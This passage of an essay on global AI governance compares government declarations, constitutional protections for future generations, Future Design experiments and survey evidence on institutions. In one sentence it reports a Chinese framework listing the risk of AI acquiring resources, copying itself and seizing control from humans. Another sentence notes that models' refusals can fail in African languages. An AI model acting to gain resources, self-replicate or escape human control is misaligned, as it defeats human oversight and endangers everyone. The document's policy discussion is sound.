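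Researchers would also have to ask about more than worry, because a message could frighten people into supporting a treaty that they still regarded as foreign interference. To measure sociological legitimacy, they should ask whether an international agency would have the right to stop a company in the respondent's own country from training a dangerous model, and whether people should obey the agency even if their own government disagreed. They should repeat the questions a month later, because an agreement meant to last for decades needs support that lasts longer than a few weeks.

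## How governments frame AI priorities and who has a say

Since 2024, many governments have signed statements about AI, and these show which reasons officials expected others to accept. Governments seldom appeal to future generations in them, even when they ask for precautions that longtermists also want.

### The reasons governments give

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) puts development first, especially in farming, health and education. The risks it lists include biased systems trained on foreign data, lost jobs, surveillance and the misuse of indigenous knowledge. Its section on safety covers cyberattacks and the risk that a military AI could make a conflict more likely by wrongly predicting one, but it does not cover human extinction.

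The strategy does refer to one aim that longtermists share, which is keeping AI under human control. In a 2021 resolution, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights asked states to ensure this and said it should become a principle of human rights. The Commission was applying a charter that protects people now, whereas a longtermist might want the same rule for the sake of trillions of future people.

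China published an action plan on global AI governance at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan treats AI as a public good that should help every country develop, and it calls for safety testing and shared warnings about threats. Its case to other countries doesn't rest on the risk of human extinction, although Chinese officials knew that argument. A Chinese standards committee's 2024 safety framework had already listed the danger of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to take control from humans.

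The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi is also mainly about growth and access to AI. Its preamble says today's choices will shape the world that future generations inherit, but nothing later in the text depends on this. The declaration quotes a Sanskrit maxim, "the world is one family", to support cheaper access to AI for all countries rather than duties to descendants.

The Paris Call, which France launched in November 2026, is much closer to longtermist priorities. The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) focuses on dangerous misuse, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, and on loss of control over AI. It never mentions future generations. The signatories cite a responsibility to protect citizens, businesses and institutions, which is a justification based on the present generation.

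Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework to manage AI's risks. He warned that power was moving from states to a few companies and people, and that AI could deepen inequality (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that AI was spreading falsehoods and that connecting it to nuclear weapons control could be catastrophic (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

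In September, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quoted the UN secretary-general naming runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as three "existential threats". Longtermists would not usually count inequality as an existential risk, so the shared word "existential" can hide a disagreement about what matters most.

| | Development | Present harms | Catastrophic risk | Future generations |
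|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Union strategy | Main theme | Bias, lost jobs, surveillance | War and attacks on infrastructure | Not among its principles |
| China's action plan | Main theme | Bias, privacy, energy use | General calls for safety testing | Not a reason it gives |
| New Delhi declaration | Main theme | Energy use, lack of skills | Not mentioned | One sentence |
| Paris Call | Brief | Cyberattacks | Main theme | Not mentioned |
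| Guterres's statements | Fairer access | Falsehoods, inequality | Runaway AI, nuclear weapons | Not among his reported reasons |

Officials who want to prevent a catastrophe evidently think they can make the case for prevention without appealing to the far future. This supports the view that governments can defend longtermist policies on other grounds. But the wording of a diplomatic text doesn't prove whether officials care about descendants, because diplomats tend to drop any phrase that another government dislikes, and a sentence that does mention descendants may commit nobody to anything.

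### Who took part and who signed

About 118 countries took part in the New Delhi summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*. Within days, 91 countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026), including the United States and China (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Only twelve African countries endorsed it, and Nigeria and South Africa were not among them.

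The Paris Call began with far fewer governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Dutch list from a day later adds Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, the only African country on it. French President Emmanuel Macron said that 18 leaders had signed by the Barbados summit.

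Several AI companies signed too, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to build in ways to shut down their models, but agreed to support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the call is too weak. A rule has less claim to authority if the companies it restrains can decide when it applies, though it is reasonable to consult them because they know their models best.

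The New Delhi declaration has many more signatories than the Paris Call but, unlike the Call, doesn't mention catastrophic risk. The Barbados summit suggests that a wider group of countries won't always put development ahead of preventing catastrophe. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants wanted an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control, as well as shared pools of computer chips for poorer countries. These aims don't conflict, and a government could make its support for one conditional on the other.

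Mottley said that small states often have no chance to give their views on rules that affect them. She also thought her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a foreign company's AI in an emergency. The switch would give Barbados control over what happens at home, but it couldn't stop a company abroad from training a model that endangered everyone. To prevent that, Barbados would need some say in rules that bind other countries.

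The UN has made it easier for countries like Barbados to be heard. In July 2026 it held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which brought together governments, companies, academics and civil society (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026)). Guterres said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. But speaking at a two-day meeting doesn't give them a vote. If the United States and China agreed on a rule, they could go ahead with it even if all 111 countries objected.

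Mubarak argues that poorer countries need genuine participation instead of token seats. He suggests that regional bodies such as the African Union set up councils to advise on the long-term risks of technology. These councils could help governments that can't each afford a team of AI experts, and could let them bring their own concerns to a global meeting. One such concern, which a UN scientific panel has pointed out, is that many AI models are less safe in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A model might refuse to explain how to make a poison when asked in English but explain it in Hausa, and a tester in London might never discover this.

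He also mentions a forecast that more than a quarter of the world's people will live in Africa by 2050. This gives longtermists a reason of their own to include African governments, because if the interests of future people should count, so should where those people will live. A treaty written by a few rich countries would leave out many people alive today and an even larger share of future generations.

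### Declarations, constitutions and courts

The broadest official statement on descendants is the UN Declaration on Future Generations, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024 along with the Pact for the Future. It defines future generations as all those who do not yet exist and will inherit the planet, with no time limit. States promise to use forecasts and scientific evidence in planning, to prepare for global shocks without making the poorest bear a disproportionate share of the costs, and to cooperate on using new technologies responsibly.

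It would be hard to describe the declaration as something Western countries imposed on everyone else, because African states helped get it through. When Russia proposed a late amendment to the pact to protect national sovereignty, the Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African countries, moved to set it aside. The motion passed with 143 votes.

The declaration doesn't specify how much present people should give up for future generations, so a government could sign it and still reject strong longtermism. Belderbos (2025) points out in *Constitutional Protections for Future Generations Among EU Member States* that the declaration also has no legal force.

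National constitutions can do more, but their effects vary greatly. Belderbos finds that 15 of the 27 EU countries have constitutional provisions on future generations or sustainable development, mostly about the environment. In Austria, twelve children and young people challenged a climate law because it set no binding emissions cuts after 2020, but the Constitutional Court dismissed the case on procedural grounds. Belgium's Constitutional Court can't directly enforce the country's clause on solidarity between generations, but it may consider the clause when ruling on other rights.

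The Brussels Court of Appeal found against the Belgian state over its climate policy. The judges repeatedly mentioned the interests of future generations, but the rights they found violated were the rights to life and private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court could protect future people only because the policy also harmed people already alive.

A case about AI would be harder to bring than one about emissions, because scientists know less about AI's long-term effects. If campaigners in Vienna asked a court to stop a company from releasing a model because it might endanger people in the year 2500, the court could more easily require the government to study the danger first than block the release.

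Some countries have created offices for future generations that can act without a lawsuit. A commissioner in Wales oversees a 2015 law that requires public bodies to consider later generations. In a 2022 review, the commissioner called the law a success overall, but the office is likely to favour the law that created it. Hungary abolished its separate commissioner but kept an ombudsman with similar duties, who can take matters to the Constitutional Court. Finland's parliament has a committee for the future, and the government must report to it once every term.

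### Speaking for people decades ahead

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo wants ordinary citizens to help represent future generations. In his method, Future Design, some participants in a discussion imagine living decades from now and speak for the people of that time.

Saijo and his colleagues tested the idea in a Japanese laboratory with groups of three. Each group chose to take either $36 or $27 to share. Taking the larger sum reduced both options by $9 for the next group, while taking the smaller sum left them unchanged. Four groups in a row would get $90 in total ($36, $27, $18 and $9) if they all took the larger sum, and $108 ($27 each) if they all took the smaller one.

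When nobody had a special role, only 28% of groups chose the smaller sum. Among groups in which the researchers asked one of the three members to negotiate on behalf of later groups, 60% did. That member had one voice out of three and no veto, so the change came from persuasion.

Results from outside Japan are mixed. In Bangladesh, people in rural areas made the sustainable choice much more often than people in cities, even when no one had a special role. In the capital, Dhaka, giving one person the role made little difference. Another method worked better there. Everyone in the group first imagined being the next group and said what they would ask of the present one, and only then made the real decision. In Nepal, asking groups to write down their reasons and advice for those who came after them also led to more sustainable choices.

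These results suggest that the method can work in very different societies, though not in the same form everywhere. One explanation for the Dhaka result is that people who expect everyone to bargain for themselves can easily ignore a lone spokesman, but they can't leave the role to others if everyone takes it.

The laboratory game leaves out much of what makes AI policy difficult. Players knew exactly how their choice would affect the next group, whose members were living people who would soon play too. Future Design makes people take the interests of later generations more seriously, but they can't use it to determine whether a particular AI system is dangerous.

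A more realistic test took place in Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, where in 2015 residents discussed the town's plans in separate groups, some as themselves and some as people living in 2060. Residents also supported higher water charges to replace old pipes, although the benefit would come largely later. They were planning 45 years ahead for a place they knew well, and nobody has shown that people from different countries, such as Nigeria and Norway, would agree on an AI treaty if they spoke for the people of 2300.

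### Which institutions people favour

Fairbrother (2024), in *Potential Institutions for Future Generations*, asked 1,000 people in each of six countries what they thought of ten ways to protect later generations. The countries were Brazil, India, Italy, Nigeria, Sweden and the United States. These were the most and least popular proposals overall:

| More popular | Less popular |
|---|---|
| A council of experts to advise on the future | Lowering the voting age to 15 |
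| Seats in parliament for people under 35 | Making future generations pay for policies that mainly benefit them |
| A duty to debate how new laws affect future generations | |
| A right to sue the government on their behalf | |

The expert council ranked first in every country except the United States, where it ranked fourth. The two less popular proposals ranked last in all six countries, below even a proposal for the World Bank to favour long-term projects at some expense to immediate problems. Longtermists recommend this kind of tradeoff, and people in Nigeria and India disliked it less than passing costs on to future generations.

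More punitive proposals were especially popular in lower-income countries. The right to sue came second or third in four of the six countries, but it was less popular in the United States and particularly in Sweden. Fairbrother suggests that people who live with corrupt or ineffective governments may trust a court to punish politicians more than they trust politicians to keep a promise. In one passage he writes "lower-inequality" countries instead, but this is probably a slip, because Sweden has little inequality and support for lawsuits was lowest there.

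The explanation is plausible, but the survey didn't test it. A Nigerian who has seen ministers go unpunished might want a judge to be able to stop them, while a Swede might expect a report from experts to be enough. However, the Nigerian and Indian samples overrepresented young, urban and educated people, who may have more confidence in courts than a poor farmer who can't afford a lawyer.

In all six countries, people who trusted existing institutions more also tended to be more supportive of new ones. An office for future generations may therefore not make up for distrust of the government, because the people who distrust the government most may see the office as part of it.

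Fairbrother also showed people different messages about the proposals. One said that better long-term decisions could reduce catastrophic risks to humanity, and another said that people today would probably have to pay more. Neither had a detectable effect. The messages may have been too weak, since specifically mentioning higher taxes clearly reduced support for a policy in the earlier four-country survey.

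### Who appoints the spokesman

A spokesman for future generations might mainly give more power to whoever appoints him. Suppose a parliament has 100 members, 46 of whom belong to the president's party. The president adds ten seats for future generations and fills them with loyal supporters. His party now has a majority, with 56 votes out of 110, and the people who will be alive in 2200 can't object if the new members ignore their interests.

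The unborn can't dismiss a spokesman who misrepresents them, so a government could even cite their interests as a reason to silence its critics.

Fair selection would reduce the problem. If the ten members were drawn by lot from a public in which 46% supported the president, he would gain a majority only if all ten were his supporters, and the chance of that is about one in 2,400. Limiting the members' powers would also help. If they could only delay a law by three months and publish their objections, the president would gain little even by choosing all ten himself.

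A lottery still selects only people who are alive today. Ten random voters are no more likely than ten ministers to know what people will want in 2200, and they may care mostly about their own pensions. Future Design helps with this by giving people with no special interest in the outcome a reason to ask what later generations would say. They may guess wrong, but it is harder for one party to decide in advance what they will guess.

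The UN has tried something similar for scientific advice. Its panel on AI has 40 members who serve as individuals, and no more than two can come from the same country. The panel can report on evidence but can't tell governments what to do. A similar body for future generations would be hard for any one government to control, though governments could easily ignore it.

The public seems to share some of these worries. Fairbrother asked about giving seats in parliament to elected representatives of future generations. This was not among the most popular proposals, although seats for people under 35 were. None of the four most popular proposals lets anyone vote on behalf of the unborn. People apparently prefer advice, debate and lawsuits, which leave the final decision to existing institutions.

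### Inclusion without agreement on reasons

People often accept a decision even when they reject the reasons for it. If a town council spends money on a library, a resident who never reads will still pay his taxes if he had a fair chance to argue against the spending and can vote for a different council next year. If legitimacy comes from a fair procedure, a far-future priority could gain it in the same way, without everyone having to accept longtermism.

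No institution gives the world's people a direct vote. In the UN General Assembly, each country has one vote, so Tuvalu counts as much as India, and many of the governments voting do not answer to their own citizens. Guterres says the UN has the legitimacy to lead because the whole world is represented there. That gives it a stronger claim than a group of rich countries, but a weaker one than a town council elected by its residents.

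Even so, wider participation could make an agreement fairer. Suppose 100 states are considering a treaty on advanced AI. Thirty rich ones want inspections because they worry about the long-term future, and 60 poorer ones mainly want computing power. If the rich states pay for shared computers and the poorer ones accept inspections, 90 states may support the treaty, though only 30 accept the longtermist reason for it. The poorer states would have helped shape the agreement they signed.

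Like any agreement based on interests, this bargain might not last if those interests changed, for instance if computer chips became cheap. The poorer states might have a more durable reason to stay if the inspectors also tested whether AI systems were safe in local languages and hospitals, because even ministers who had never thought about the distant future would value those tests.

Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain access to markets. This could make the promises much more effective, but it could also be unfair. A start-up in Nairobi would have to follow rules that its own government had no part in writing. Inviting Kenya to sign afterwards would not fix this, because Kenya could hardly refuse.

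A procedure also has to let people reverse a decision if they change their minds. A fair majority could fund research or set rules for testing AI models for far-future reasons without asking too much of those who disagree, because governments can later cancel the budget or change the rules. A thirty-year AI halt that poor countries couldn't leave would ask more of them, since many of the people who missed out on medicines would be dead before anyone reconsidered. Poor countries would have a stronger reason to accept a halt if it lapsed every five years unless most of them voted to renew it, though companies might then wait for the vote to fail.
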